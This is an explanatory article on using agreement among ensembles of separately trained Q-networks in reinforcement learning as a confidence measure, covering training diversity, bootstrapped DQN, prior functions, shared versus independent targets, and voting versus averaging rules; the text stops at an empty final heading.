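# Agreement among independently trained Q-networks as a measure of confidence in an action

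## What a Q-network recommends and why several are consulted

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from rewards and penalties instead of from examples of the right action. One common family of methods trains a neural network, called a Q-network, to estimate how much reward will follow each available action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Some action always has the highest estimate, even in a situation unlike any in the training, and the output looks the same whether or not the situation is familiar. One remedy is to train several networks separately on the same task and compare the actions they rate highest. The agent goes ahead if nearly all of them agree, and has reason to be careful if they split.

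### A board with a goal and a lava cell

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, used a board of 5 by 5 cells containing an agent, one goal cell and one lava cell. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, entering the lava gives −1, and either event ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after fifty steps with a reward of 0. The starting layout varies between boards, so memorizing one route is not enough.

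The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose an action, here a picture of the board. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring cell. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each move, and it is zero for almost every move. An agent that considered only the next reward would therefore have no preference most of the time. It needs the *Q-value*, which is the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. The action with the highest Q-value is the *greedy action*.

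Most versions also include a *discount*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and the goal three moves away, the correct first move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, the second 0.9 and the last 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses these figures in an example with a short strip of cells. He also shows that only the final move has any value when γ = 0, while both directions are worth 1 in the middle of the strip when γ = 1, because a detour then does not reduce the reward.

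Kenton and colleagues did not discount future rewards, so on their board a step away from the goal is worth as much as a step towards it, provided the agent still has enough time to reach the goal. Two good networks can pick different moves in such a state without either being wrong.

### How a network learns Q-values

Q-learning starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after each move. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s'. The algorithm then moves its estimate Q(s,a) some way towards this target:

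r + γ max Q(s',a')

The maximum runs over all actions a' available in s'. If the move ended the episode, the target is just r.

In Murphy's strip, all estimates start at zero and each correction moves an estimate all the way to its target. The first episode to end at the goal sets the value of the last move to 1. The second sets the value of the move before it to 0.9, and the third sets the one before that to 0.81. Each estimate is calculated from the one after it, so errors spread backwards in the same way as correct values.

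A table of Q-values is enough for a strip, but on the 5 by 5 board the agent, goal and lava can stand in 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 arrangements, and a table holds no information about arrangements the agent has never encountered. A *Q-network* replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state (for Kenton and colleagues, the colours of the pixels) and outputs one Q-value per action. All states share the same weights, so training on one board changes the estimates for other boards. This allows the network to estimate Q-values for unfamiliar boards, but those estimates may be wrong.

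The deep Q-network (DQN) became famous in 2015 for beating people at various Atari games. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and the target, with two additions that keep the process stable.

- The *replay buffer* is a store of past moves, each recorded as state, action, reward and next state. The training program draws random batches from the store instead of using each move once as it happens. It gets more out of every move, and the examples in a batch no longer come from adjacent moments of one game. The buffer on the lava board held 10,000 entries, and each batch had 32.
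- The *target network* is a frozen copy of the Q-network. The target contains the network's own estimates, so every change to the weights moves the target as well, and Murphy describes the network as "chasing its own tail". DQN computes the targets with the frozen copy and refreshes that copy only at intervals. Kenton and colleagues refreshed it every 1,000 episodes, in a training run of a million.

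During training the agent also takes some random actions, since otherwise it would never find out what many actions lead to. After training it always takes the greedy action.

### Why one network expresses no doubt

Suppose a network outputs 0.8 for "left" and 0.3 for "up". The 0.8 is a prediction of reward, not an 80% chance that "left" is the right move, and the gap of 0.5 does not measure how safe the choice is. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) write in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* that common strategies approximate the value of an action "by a single number". A single number does not show how much evidence supports it.

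The softmax formula can convert Q-values into percentages, giving each action a share that grows exponentially with its value, but the percentages depend on a "temperature" that the designer chooses. In this two-way choice, the same Q-values give "left" 62% at a temperature of 1 and over 99% at 0.1.

A wide gap may not come from evidence. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that a network gives to combinations of state and action missing from its data. They note that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough data nearby. In one of their experiments, two agents used the same algorithm, a relative of DQN for continuous actions, to learn to control a simulated hopping robot from the same stream of data. The first agent produced the data by acting, while the second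 only learned from it. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

An agent that is still learning will try an action whose value it overestimates, receive less reward than predicted and lower the estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed record never gets that correction. Neither does a Q-network in use after training, which can act on the inflated value but doesn't update it when the result is worse than predicted.

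Taking the maximum of several estimates adds an upward bias, because it favours estimates that are too high. If four moves are truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 0.10. This bias affects both the choice of action and the training target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that DQN overestimated action values substantially in some Atari games, and proposed Double DQN, which selects the best next action with the current network and evaluates it with the frozen copy.

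Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, attribute this to its use of a copied network, which makes much the same errors as the original. They instead trained two Q-functions on separate batches of data, with each evaluating the other's choices. This method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less. Their aim was better training targets, but for measuring confidence too, a second estimate is useful to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.

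### Ensembles and bagging

The practice of consulting several predictors is older than deep learning. An *ensemble* is a set of models for the same task whose outputs are combined, and each model in it is a *member*. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced *bagging*, a simple way to make members from one data set. Each member is trained on its own resample, which has as many examples as the original set, drawn at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The members' predictions are then averaged if they are numbers, or put to a vote if they are categories. With decision trees, bagging cut classification errors by between 6% and 77%, depending on the data set.

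Bagging works for unstable methods, meaning those where a small change in the data can change the model a lot, and Breiman counted neural networks among them. In one of his examples, the correct label for an input is "1" in 90% of cases and "2" in the rest, and a model trained on a random sample predicts "1" 60% of the time. A single model is then right 58% of the time, while a vote among many such models nearly always gives "1", which is right 90% of the time. But if most models lean towards the wrong answer, the vote is wrong nearly every time, which is more often than a single model would be.

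Resampling the data for each member (bagging) may be unnecessary for neural networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained each member on the full data set and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. This gave good results, and bagging made performance worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each member has less to learn from.

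Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used ensembles more to measure uncertainty than to improve accuracy, which is also their purpose here. Training pushes every member towards the same answers wherever there are data. Elsewhere, each member's output depends on its starting weights and on chance in its training. Members should therefore agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found higher uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data. On a toy problem, though, the spread among the predictions of networks trained on squared error was a poorer measure of uncertainty than one from networks trained to predict their own margin of error. An ordinary DQN does not predict its margin of error, so their good results do not automatically apply to it.

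Kenton and colleagues trained nine DQNs from different starting weights and reported each network's Q-values for an unfamiliar board on which a step to the left led into lava. One network gave that step the highest Q-value, and someone using only that network would have had no warning of the mistake. Averaging the Q-values of all nine networks produced an action that avoided the lava.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

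*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Robaglia and colleagues, 2019) uses coins to illustrate two causes of uncertainty about an outcome. Nobody can predict the next flip of a fair coin, however many flips they have seen. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is due to chance. If a coin always lands the same way up but we don't know which way, the first flip is just as hard to predict, and seeing it removes all doubt about later flips. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which is due to missing knowledge.

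Disagreement among members is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, not risk in general. Suppose the floor of the board were slippery, so that a step onto the goal succeeded nine times in ten and otherwise slid the agent into the lava. The Q-value of that step is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Well-trained members would all output about 0.8, and if no other move had a higher value, they would all recommend the step despite its one-in-ten chance of ending in the lava.

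Disagreement is only a rough sign of missing knowledge. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), which applies an ensemble to simulated driving, calls it a "heuristic proxy" for epistemic uncertainty. The members of that ensemble predict what the car will observe next, and they may agree even when a vehicle is hidden from view, if everything visible is easy to predict.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, corrects the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, because more of the same data may not remove it. If the lava board had a purple cell, and no training board had one, a million more boards without purple cells would not show whether purple is harmful, but a single step onto the cell might. Young also proves that the spread of an ensemble can fail to track the uncertainty it should measure. In one training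 regime, the members converge on the same answer and the spread falls to zero while the uncertainty remains. In another, where the networks fit a fixed data set exactly, the spread is noise left over from the starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. These results are about prediction, not Q-learning, but they are a good reason to check agreement against actual mistakes before relying on it.

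### The procedure in five steps

Researchers have combined reinforcement learners by vote since at least 2008, and *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* applied the idea to neural Q-networks in 2010. In 2016, Osband and colleagues' bootstrapped DQN used differences among networks to guide exploration. Kenton and colleagues tested safety in 2019, including whether an ensemble can be used to detect when to call for help.

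1. Train several Q-networks for the same task, with enough difference in their starting weights or their data that they are able to disagree.
2. In each state, find the greedy action of every member. Take the action that most of them favour, or follow one member picked at random.
3. Express the agreement as a number. If seven of nine members favour the same move, for example, the share is 78%.
4. Test on situations outside the training set whether low agreement really does go with mistakes, and choose a threshold accordingly.
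5. In use, when agreement falls below the threshold, switch to a fallback policy (a simple, trusted rule) or ask a person.

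## Training networks that are able to disagree

Copies of one trained network would agree on every action, even a wrong one, so the networks in an ensemble must be trained differently in some way. A designer can vary the starting weights, the data, the training targets or the design of the network.

### Different starting weights

Kenton and colleagues trained nine DQNs from different starting weights. This can be enough to make the networks disagree, because many settings of the weights fit the recorded moves about equally well.

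*UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) treats K networks with independent starting weights as K guesses at the true Q-values, made before seeing any data. Training updates each guess to fit the data, so the trained networks approximate K samples from the posterior distribution over Q-values. If seven of nine networks then give "left" the highest Q-value, the probability that "left" is the best action should be roughly 78%. This interpretation relies on several approximations, so the percentage is a first estimate that still needs testing.

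Ensemble members that start from different weights can still become identical during training. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, give the example of linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Its loss has a single lowest point, so every member converges to the same model and the ensemble shows no uncertainty. Deep networks avoid this because their loss has many low points.

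### Bootstrapped DQN step by step

Ensemble members are classically made to differ by training each one on a different resample of the data. A reinforcement learner's data arrive one move at a time, so there is no finished data set to resample. Osband and colleagues solved this in bootstrapped DQN by choosing, for each new move, which members may learn from it.

1. The network has a shared body, which processes the image, and K *heads*, each of which outputs a full set of Q-values. The Atari version had ten heads. The algorithm also works with K entirely separate networks.
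2. At the start of an episode the program picks one head at random, and the agent takes that head's greedy action until the episode ends.
3. After each move the program draws a *mask*, which is a row of K numbers, one per head. In the simplest version each number is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The mask goes into the replay buffer along with the state, action, reward and next state.
4. For training, the program draws a batch of stored moves and computes a separate target for every head, using that head's own target network. The target for head k is r + γ Q̄ₖ(s', a*), where a* is the greedy action of head k in s' and Q̄ₖ is the frozen copy of the same head.
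5. The program multiplies each head's correction by that head's number in the mask. A head with a 0 learns nothing from the move, and since the mask stays with the move in the buffer, this never changes.

With p = 0.5, each head learns from about half of the moves. With p = 1, every head learns from all of them, so there is no resampling. Drawing the mask numbers from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 comes closest to Breiman's resampling, because a move can then count more than once for a head.

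Osband and colleagues tried several values of p on Atari, drawing the masks once per episode, and found that the algorithm performed about equally well with all of them, which they called "strange". They used p = 1 because a head that trains on only part of each batch needs more batches to learn as much. The ten heads in their main results therefore trained on the same data and differed only in their starting weights. The heads still learned distinct ways of playing, each with a high score.

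Their main explanation is the separate target networks. In ordinary supervised learning all members fit the same labels, but here each head fits labels that come partly from its own estimates, so a small initial difference can grow. Suppose two members of an ensemble on the lava board, A and B, disagree about a cell the agent has hardly visited. Both value a move left from that cell at 0.2, but by chance A values the untried move right at 0.4 and B values it at −0.1. With γ = 0.9, A's target for stepping into the cell is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, while B's is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the alternative to stepping in is worth 0.3, A recommends the step and B does not. Their disagreement about an unfamiliar cell has spread to the cell before it, where the agent may have been many times.

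Osband and colleagues gave two other explanations. Atari games are deterministic, so a recorded move contains no noise for resampling to expose. DQN also learns slowly, so even with p = 0.5 the heads would probably have received nearly identical moves. In a separate curve-fitting test on noisy data, they found resampling essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates, and they warned that starting weights alone will not always be enough. The Atari comparison also measured game scores, so it shows that an agent can explore and play well without masks, but not whether the heads disagreed in the right places.

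### When resampling helps

The noise explanation fits what Dwaracherla and colleagues found later. In their analysis, resampling adds little if the signal-to-noise ratio is the same for all inputs, but can add a lot if it varies. They also noted that an earlier finding that resampling doesn't help came from small ensembles on problems with little noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' finding that bagging made neural networks worse is therefore not a general rule. Resampling is more likely to help networks learn to drive a car through a junction with unpredictable traffic than to play an Atari game.

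Another reason to resample the training data is that a few unusual examples can mislead a learner. *Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs* (2013) bagged lists of decision rules for planning problems in which one bad rule could recommend a fatal action. Such a rule typically rested on only a few examples, so most of the other lists, trained on different samples, did not contain it. Bagging was very effective at avoiding fatal actions in these experiments. The same reasoning should apply to a Q-network that overestimates an action because of one lucky episode, although a network spreads the influence of each example more widely than a list of rules does.

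*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Anti-Jamming Dynamic Spectrum Access*, a 2026 design for radios that must avoid interference, uses five heads and draws a new mask for each head in every training batch. Each head uses a given example with probability 0.6. A head that skips an example in one batch may train on it in a later one, so over a long training run all heads can see all the data. This makes the differences between heads less permanent than with masks stored in the buffer.

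In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained an ensemble for a simulated self-driving car and kept the members' training data different throughout. They gave each member its own replay buffer and added each new move to each buffer with a fixed probability. They note that the buffers can be implemented with hardly more memory than one shared buffer.

### Randomized prior functions

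Resampling cannot produce doubt about something that the data never hint at. If every recorded reward is zero, every resample contains only zeros, and members trained on them may all conclude that nothing anywhere is worth anything. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to give each member a second network with random weights that never change. Hoel and colleagues write the Q-value of member k as

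Qₖ(s,a) = f(s,a; θₖ) + β p(s,a; θ̂ₖ)

Here f is the trainable network and p is the fixed one, called the *prior function*. They have the same architecture but separate weights, θₖ and θ̂ₖ. The number β sets how strongly the prior function counts. Training changes only f, but it compares the whole sum with the target, which also contains the sum for the next state.

Suppose β = 1 and an action's true value in a familiar state is 0.8. If member A's prior function outputs 0.3 there, A's trainable network learns to output 0.5. If member B's prior function outputs −0.2, B's trainable network learns to output 1.0. Both sums are 0.8, so the members agree. In an unfamiliar state, the trainable networks have not learned to compensate for their prior functions, so the two sums will usually differ.

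Random starting weights have a similar effect at first, but training changes those weights and may erase it. Training does not change the prior function, but using one adds another setting to choose, β. A very small β makes the prior function irrelevant, while a very large one makes the trainable network use much of its capacity to cancel the prior function's random output.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that the method is efficient for linear models and showed that it scaled to large problems far better than earlier attempts. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) later found prior functions crucial for improving on plain ensembles in *joint predictions*, which are predictions about several inputs at once. Choosing between two actions involves a joint prediction, because the choice depends on how the errors in their estimated values are correlated. The test favoured prior functions, though,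 because they were drawn from the same random process that generated the data, and that process is unknown in a real task.

Dwaracherla and colleagues separated the two ingredients by comparing plain ensembles, ensembles with prior functions, and ensembles with both prior functions and resampling. For linear regression with known noise they could calculate the ideal answer. A large ensemble with both ingredients and the right settings matches it exactly. If an ensemble has only prior functions and is correct on average, its distance from the ideal (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match) is at least

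½ Σ ln[(1 + T γ̄) / (1 + T γᵢ)]

Here T is the number of examples, γᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio along the i-th direction of the input (not the discount factor), and γ̄ is the average of these ratios. The bound is zero if all the ratios are equal. With 100 examples and two directions whose ratios are 1 and 0.01, it is about 1.3. The ensemble's uncertainty is then wrong along at least one direction, however well its prior functions are tuned.

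On classification tasks, plain ensembles of neural networks did better than single networks, and ensembles with the two ingredients did significantly better still. These tests did not involve Q-learning. Prior functions may add less there because separate targets are another source of diversity.

### Separate or shared experience

Separately trained agents each collect their own moves. They differ more as a result, because an agent that prefers one part of the board early on visits it more and learns more about it. Separate training also multiplies the number of moves needed by the number of agents, which is practical in a fast simulator but often impossible on a physical machine.

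Bootstrapped DQN shares experience instead. One head acts in each episode and all heads learn from it, so with ten heads, other heads chose about nine tenths of the moves that each head learns from. This can make each head a worse player, but it helps in measuring confidence because all heads have evidence about the same states. If the members of an ensemble have each explored a different part of the board, a split vote in one part may only mean that some members have never been there.

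### Separate or shared targets

Many ensemble methods reduce overestimation by computing one target for all members, usually from the average or the minimum of their estimates. In the example of the rarely visited cell, averaging A and B gives the untried move a value of 0.15, which is below the 0.2 for moving left. Both members therefore receive the target 0.18 for stepping into the cell. Training toward this shared target reduces their disagreement about the step, even though it adds no information about the cell.

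Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that shared targets can cause a worse problem than hiding uncertainty. They studied learning from a fixed record, where an agent should avoid actions it knows little about. A common method is to subtract the standard deviation across members from each value as a penalty. With *independent targets*, each member learns from its own estimates, and the program subtracts the penalty only afterwards. With *shared targets*, all members learn from the same target, which already includes the penalty.

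They derived the resulting penalties for infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse than real ones. After many rounds of training the penalties are, in simplified notation:

- Independent targets: √ average of [(1 + γC + γ²C² + …) d]²
- Shared targets: (1 + γC + γ²C² + …) √ average of d²

The average is over the members. The term d is the part of a member's estimates that comes from its starting weights and remains after training. The matrix C describes how similar each recorded move is to the moves that would follow, and the sum in parentheses carries effects back along chains of moves.

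The two formulas differ only in the order of the steps, but the order can change the sign of the penalty because entries of the matrix can be negative. If the penalty for one move combines two leftovers, the first with a spread of 1 and a weight of 1 and the second with a spread of 2 and a weight of −0.6, the formula for shared targets combines the spreads themselves and gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Subtracting this negative penalty raises the value, so the agent receives a bonus for an action it should avoid. The formula for independent targets combines the leftovers before taking the spread, so its penalty can never be negative. In this example, it is √(1 + 1.44), or about 1.56, if the leftovers are uncorrelated.

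To check that this can happen, they generated small random data sets of five episodes with five moves each and used linear models, for which the same formulas hold. They ran 1,000 simulations and excluded those in which the values were prone to diverge. Shared targets produced a bonus for at least one move in 221 simulations.

The benchmark results also favor independent targets. Ghasemipour and colleagues built an algorithm called MSG that trains completely separate networks on independent targets. They tested it on mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot must learn a route from recordings of aimless walking. On the two largest mazes, MSG with 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4, while the best earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets differed from MSG by only two lines of code, but they failed completely on the harder mazes with either 4 or 64 networks. On simpler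 walking and running tasks, four networks that shared the minimum as their target did as well as MSG, but increasing the number to 64 lowered their performance on 7 of 12 data sets.

MSG uses the spread of values to train a controller for continuous movements and is scored by the reward that the controller earns, so it provides indirect evidence about votes among Q-networks. The argument about targets still applies, because a DQN that learns from a group's estimates loses its independence in the same way. MSG's results also show a general limit of ensembles. On some data sets, such as those with only expert behaviour, MSG needed an additional penalty on unrecorded actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that this is because an ensemble cannot accurately predict the value of bad actions if the data contain none.

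### Members that become too similar

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, examined two algorithms whose members train on shared targets. EnsembleDQN uses the average of its members' estimates as the target, and MaxminDQN uses the minimum. They used a similarity index that is high when two networks arrange the same inputs similarly. After training, the output layers of two members were more than 96% similar in almost all cases, even though each member had learned from its own random batches.

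Some of this similarity is desirable. Two different networks trained to reproduce a sine wave had outputs that were 98% similar, as they should be if both networks have learned the curve. An experiment in which all members began with identical weights is more telling. On two of three games, the standard versions of the algorithms performed about as well as they had with different starting weights, so those differences had apparently contributed little. In bootstrapped DQN, which uses separate targets, different starting weights were enough to keep ten heads distinct.

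To fix this, Sheikh and Bölöni added a term to the loss that rewards differences in the overall size of the members' weights. They measured these differences with indices of income inequality, such as the Gini coefficient. The similarity of the members' outputs fell to around 90%. The best variant at least doubled the score on the game PixelCopter and raised the score on Asterix by at least half.

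Training networks to have weights of unequal size is a doubtful remedy when the goal is to measure confidence. Two networks can compute the same function with weights of very different size, so unequal weights do not guarantee different recommendations. A term that pushes the networks apart also acts in familiar states, where disagreement would wrongly indicate uncertainty. Prior functions seem better suited, since training can cancel their effect wherever there are data.

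### Separate networks or heads on a shared body

Heads require much less computation than complete networks, but Osband and colleagues acknowledged that a shared body reduces diversity. If the body maps an unfamiliar board to the same features as a familiar one, every head receives the familiar features and the vote can be unanimous. The heads also interfere with each other's training, because ten heads send ten corrections to one body and effectively raise its learning rate. In some games, this made learning stop too early at a mediocre level. Dividing the corrections by ten gave the best final scores but slowed early learning.

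Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced MSG's separate networks with a shared network with several heads, and also tested two other designs that need less compute. All three were competitive on the simpler tasks but very unreliable on the mazes, where they failed with most settings. Separate networks are the safer choice when agreement is supposed to guard against serious mistakes and there is enough compute to train them.

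### Mixed architectures and unstable members

Members can also differ in design. *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2010) recommended mixing networks of different layouts, based on a pole-balancing task. Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, combined DQN, Double DQN and three other variants. Their system, ACED-DQN, gives more weight to the Q-values of members with smaller recent prediction errors. It distributes training examples by a similar rule, so a member tends to receive the examples it already predicts well. Jang and Kim describe this as each member learning mainly from its own experience, although the rule depends on prediction errors, not on which member made the move.

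ACED-DQN was tested on 26 Atari games whose objectives and level of randomness changed every 200,000 steps. It had the best result in 50.5% of comparisons. An ensemble with the same weighting, but built from copies of the strong algorithm Rainbow, had the best result in 22.6%. ACED-DQN with randomly selected members performed about as well as the weighted version, which suggests that much of the gain came from the varied training.

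An ensemble of varied designs can play better than one of identical designs, but its disagreements can be harder to interpret because they have more possible causes. Jang and Kim argue that Double DQN converges to different values from DQN even with unlimited data. If that happens in practice, the two may continue to disagree in states on which both have trained extensively, and low agreement would partly reflect the choice of algorithms.

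Instability in training is another cause of disagreement that has nothing to do with missing knowledge. Elliott (2018) observes in his dissertation, *The wisdom of the crowd*, that an agent can solve a task and, a few updates later, perform like an untrained one. Bagging the estimates of several Q-functions improved results on every task and with every learning method he tried, and needed fewer interactions with the environment. He traced the gain to greater stability in the part of the Q-function that distinguishes between actions, which determines the greedy action. This is good evidence for combining members. The instability also means that training can stop while a single member is performing badly, and its vote will then differ from the others' even in an easy state.

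### A default recipe

The design of Hoel and colleagues' driving agent combines most of the features the evidence favours and is a reasonable starting point for a new task.

1. Train about ten separate networks of the same design, each with its own random starting weights. Use heads on a shared body only if separate networks cost too much.
2. Compute each member's targets from that member's own target network, and never from an average or minimum across members. Of all the choices this has the strongest support, and it costs almost nothing if the networks are separate anyway.
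3. Add a fixed prior function to every member. Choose β by trying several values on situations kept out of training, such as a set of unused boards.
4. Let the members take turns at acting, one per episode, and share the moves. If outcomes are noisy, decide once for each move which members may learn from it, and store that decision. If the environment is deterministic, let all members learn from everything.
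5. Before using the ensemble, test each member alone, and replace any that plays much worse than the rest. Then compare the votes on familiar and unfamiliar boards. If the members are nearly unanimous on both but still make mistakes on the unfamiliar ones, they are too similar, and a larger β or separate experience is worth trying.

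## Choosing the action: majority vote, random member or average

After training, the agent needs a rule that turns the members' Q-values into one action. Let K be the number of members and Qₖ(s,a) the value that member k gives to action a in state s. We write argmaxₐ for the action that maximizes the expression after it. Four rules are common.

- *Majority vote*: argmaxₐ Σₖ 1[a is the greedy action of member k]. The bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. A random draw usually settles ties.
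- *Random member*: argmaxₐ Qⱼ(s,a), where j is a member drawn at random with equal chances. The program can draw a new j at every step, or draw one at the start of an episode and keep it until the end.
- *Q-averaging*: argmaxₐ (1/K) Σₖ Qₖ(s,a).
- *Rank voting*: argmaxₐ Σₖ rₖ(s,a), where rₖ(s,a) is the number of actions that member k values less than a. With four possible moves, a member gives 3 points to its favourite and 0 to the move it values least.

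If the random-member rule draws a new network at every step, it takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the votes, whereas a majority vote always takes the action with the most votes.

### Members as voters

Chourasia and Singla (2019), in *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory*, treat the members as voters, the actions as candidates and the Q-values as ballots. All four rules then have the same form:

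argmaxₐ Σₖ fₖ(a)

Here fₖ(a) is the score that member k's ballot gives action a. If the member's greedy action scores 1 and the others 0, this is plurality voting. If actions score points according to their rank, it is the Borda count. Using the Q-value itself as the score is equivalent to averaging, since dividing the sum by K doesn't change the winner. If only one randomly drawn ballot counts, the method is lottery voting.

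"Majority vote" is a slightly misleading name, because the winning action needs only the most votes, not more than half. Van Hasselt (2011), in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*, prefers "plurality voting" for this reason and shows how it can go wrong when several actions are equally good. In his example, ten members choose among four actions, three of which are optimal, and four members vote for the bad one. If the other six split their votes evenly, the bad action wins with four votes against two for each good one. Ties between optimal actions are common on the undiscounted lava board.

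Approval voting, which van Hasselt also tested, reduces this problem by letting a member vote for every action it rates highly. If the six members in the example vote for all three good actions, each of those actions gets six votes and the bad one still gets four.

Rank voting takes second choices into account, which can reverse the outcome. Suppose five networks control a car that can swerve left, swerve right or brake. Two rank the actions left, brake, right, two rank them right, brake, left, and the fifth ranks them brake, right, left. Braking has the fewest first choices and loses the vote, but it wins the Borda count with 6 points against 5 for right and 4 for left. It would also beat either alternative by three to two in a direct comparison. The rankings come from van Hasselt, but the car example does not. A disadvantage of ranks is that they don't reflect how much the values differ.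 A member that values two actions at 1.0 and 0.99 produces the same ranking as one that values them at 1.0 and −1.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system can meet all of a short list of desirable criteria. Van Hasselt points out that some of these criteria don't matter for an ensemble. Networks don't vote tactically and don't need to be treated fairly, so one network could decide everything if it were the best. He considers it more sensible to require that an action never loses because a member ranks it higher. Plurality voting and the Borda count meet this requirement, but instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the action with the fewest first choices, does not.

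### Vote or average

Suppose three members value two actions at (1.0, 0.9), (1.0, 0.9) and (0, 5). The first action wins the vote by two to one, but averaging selects the second, with a mean of 2.27 against 0.67. The third member's estimate of 5 is large enough to outweigh the other two members. On the lava board that estimate must be an error, since no sequence of moves earns more than 1. In a task without such a limit, the third member might have learned about a large reward that the others have missed.

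Averaging does better if the values are (0.50, 0.49), (0.50, 0.49) and (−1, 0.49). Two members value the two actions almost equally, while the third predicts that the first action leads into lava. The first action still wins the vote by two to one, but its average is 0, against 0.49 for the second. A vote ignores how large each member's preference is, which protects the agent from one wildly wrong network but can also make it ignore a justified warning.

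An intermediate option is to use a softmax to convert each member's Q-values into fractions of one vote, then add up the fractions for each action. At a temperature of 0.05, this rule selects the first action in the first example, by 1.76 votes to 1.24, and the safe second action in the other example, by 1.90 to 1.10. At a temperature of 0.1, however, the second action wins in the first example, by 1.54 to 1.46, because of the single estimate of 5.

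Hans and Udluft compare voting and averaging most directly in *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left, right or not at all, with random noise added to every force. The training data came from random actions, under which the pole fell after about six steps. They generated 50 data sets of each size and counted how many of the resulting controllers could repeatedly balance the pole for 3,000 steps. They used a standard network with two hidden layers and a deep one with eight. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the successes out of 50, first for voting and then for averaging.

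| Ensemble | 25 training episodes | 50 training episodes | 100 training episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One standard network | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| One deep network | 14 | 22 | 24 |
| 20 standard networks | 34 / 34 | 37 / 35 | 48 / 50 |
| 20 deep networks | 32 / 30 | 40 / 37 | 48 / 42 |
| 10 standard and 10 deep | 37 / 31 | 43 / 39 | 50 / 43 |

Voting and averaging both did much better than a single network. With 100 training episodes, 37 of 50 single standard networks succeeded, compared with all 50 mixed ensembles of twenty networks that voted and 43 of the 50 that averaged. For mixed ensembles, voting beat averaging in all twelve combinations of ensemble size and amount of training data. For ensembles of only standard networks, the two rules did about equally well, with averaging slightly ahead at 100 episodes. In one test of five deep networks, averaging succeeded 37 times and voting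 26, although the average time the pole stayed up was almost the same.

Hans and Udluft suggest two reasons for the advantage of voting. One is that networks of different designs may produce Q-values in different ranges, so that some count for more in the average. The other is that a single very bad network can dominate the average. The first reason fits the table well, since the advantage was most consistent where the designs were mixed. But a difference of two or three successes out of 50 could be due to chance, and the task has only three actions.

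In Faußer and Schwenker's *Selective Neural Network Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, voting did slightly better than averaging in mazes but worse in Tetris, which has more actions. They trained 100 networks of the same design and tested random groups of them. In the mazes, groups of five earned 14.62 by vote and 14.44 by averaging, against 13.87 for a single network. In a hard version of Tetris that has only S- and Z-shaped pieces, groups of five completed 140.8 rows by vote and 147.0 by averaging, against 129.7 for a single network. The gap was wider early in training, when they completed 109.9 rows by vote and 127.6 by averaging. With 50 networks, the two rules were about equal.

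A likely explanation is that a piece can land in 17 ways on a board ten columns wide, so five votes can easily scatter over several good placements. Averaging instead uses each network's values for all 17. A small ensemble choosing among many actions therefore has more to gain from averaging, if its members have the same design and produce values on the same scale.

Ensembles can also combine different learning algorithms. Wiering and van Hasselt did this in 2008 on a set of maze problems, after tuning each algorithm separately. Majority voting was among the rules that beat the single algorithms overall, although Faußer and Schwenker note that single Q-learners seemed to do better than the ensembles on the harder problems.

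Van Hasselt later compared eight rules for combining seven algorithms. On a small grid with very noisy rewards, plurality voting earned the most reward after training, 6.19 per step, against 6.03 for the best single algorithm. In that test the members drew their votes at random, in proportion to how strongly they preferred each action. When every member voted for its greedy action, as Q-networks normally do, plurality voting earned 3.25 and the Borda count came first with 4.53. The order of the rules thus depended on how the members voted, and it may well differ on another task.

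### Following one member at random

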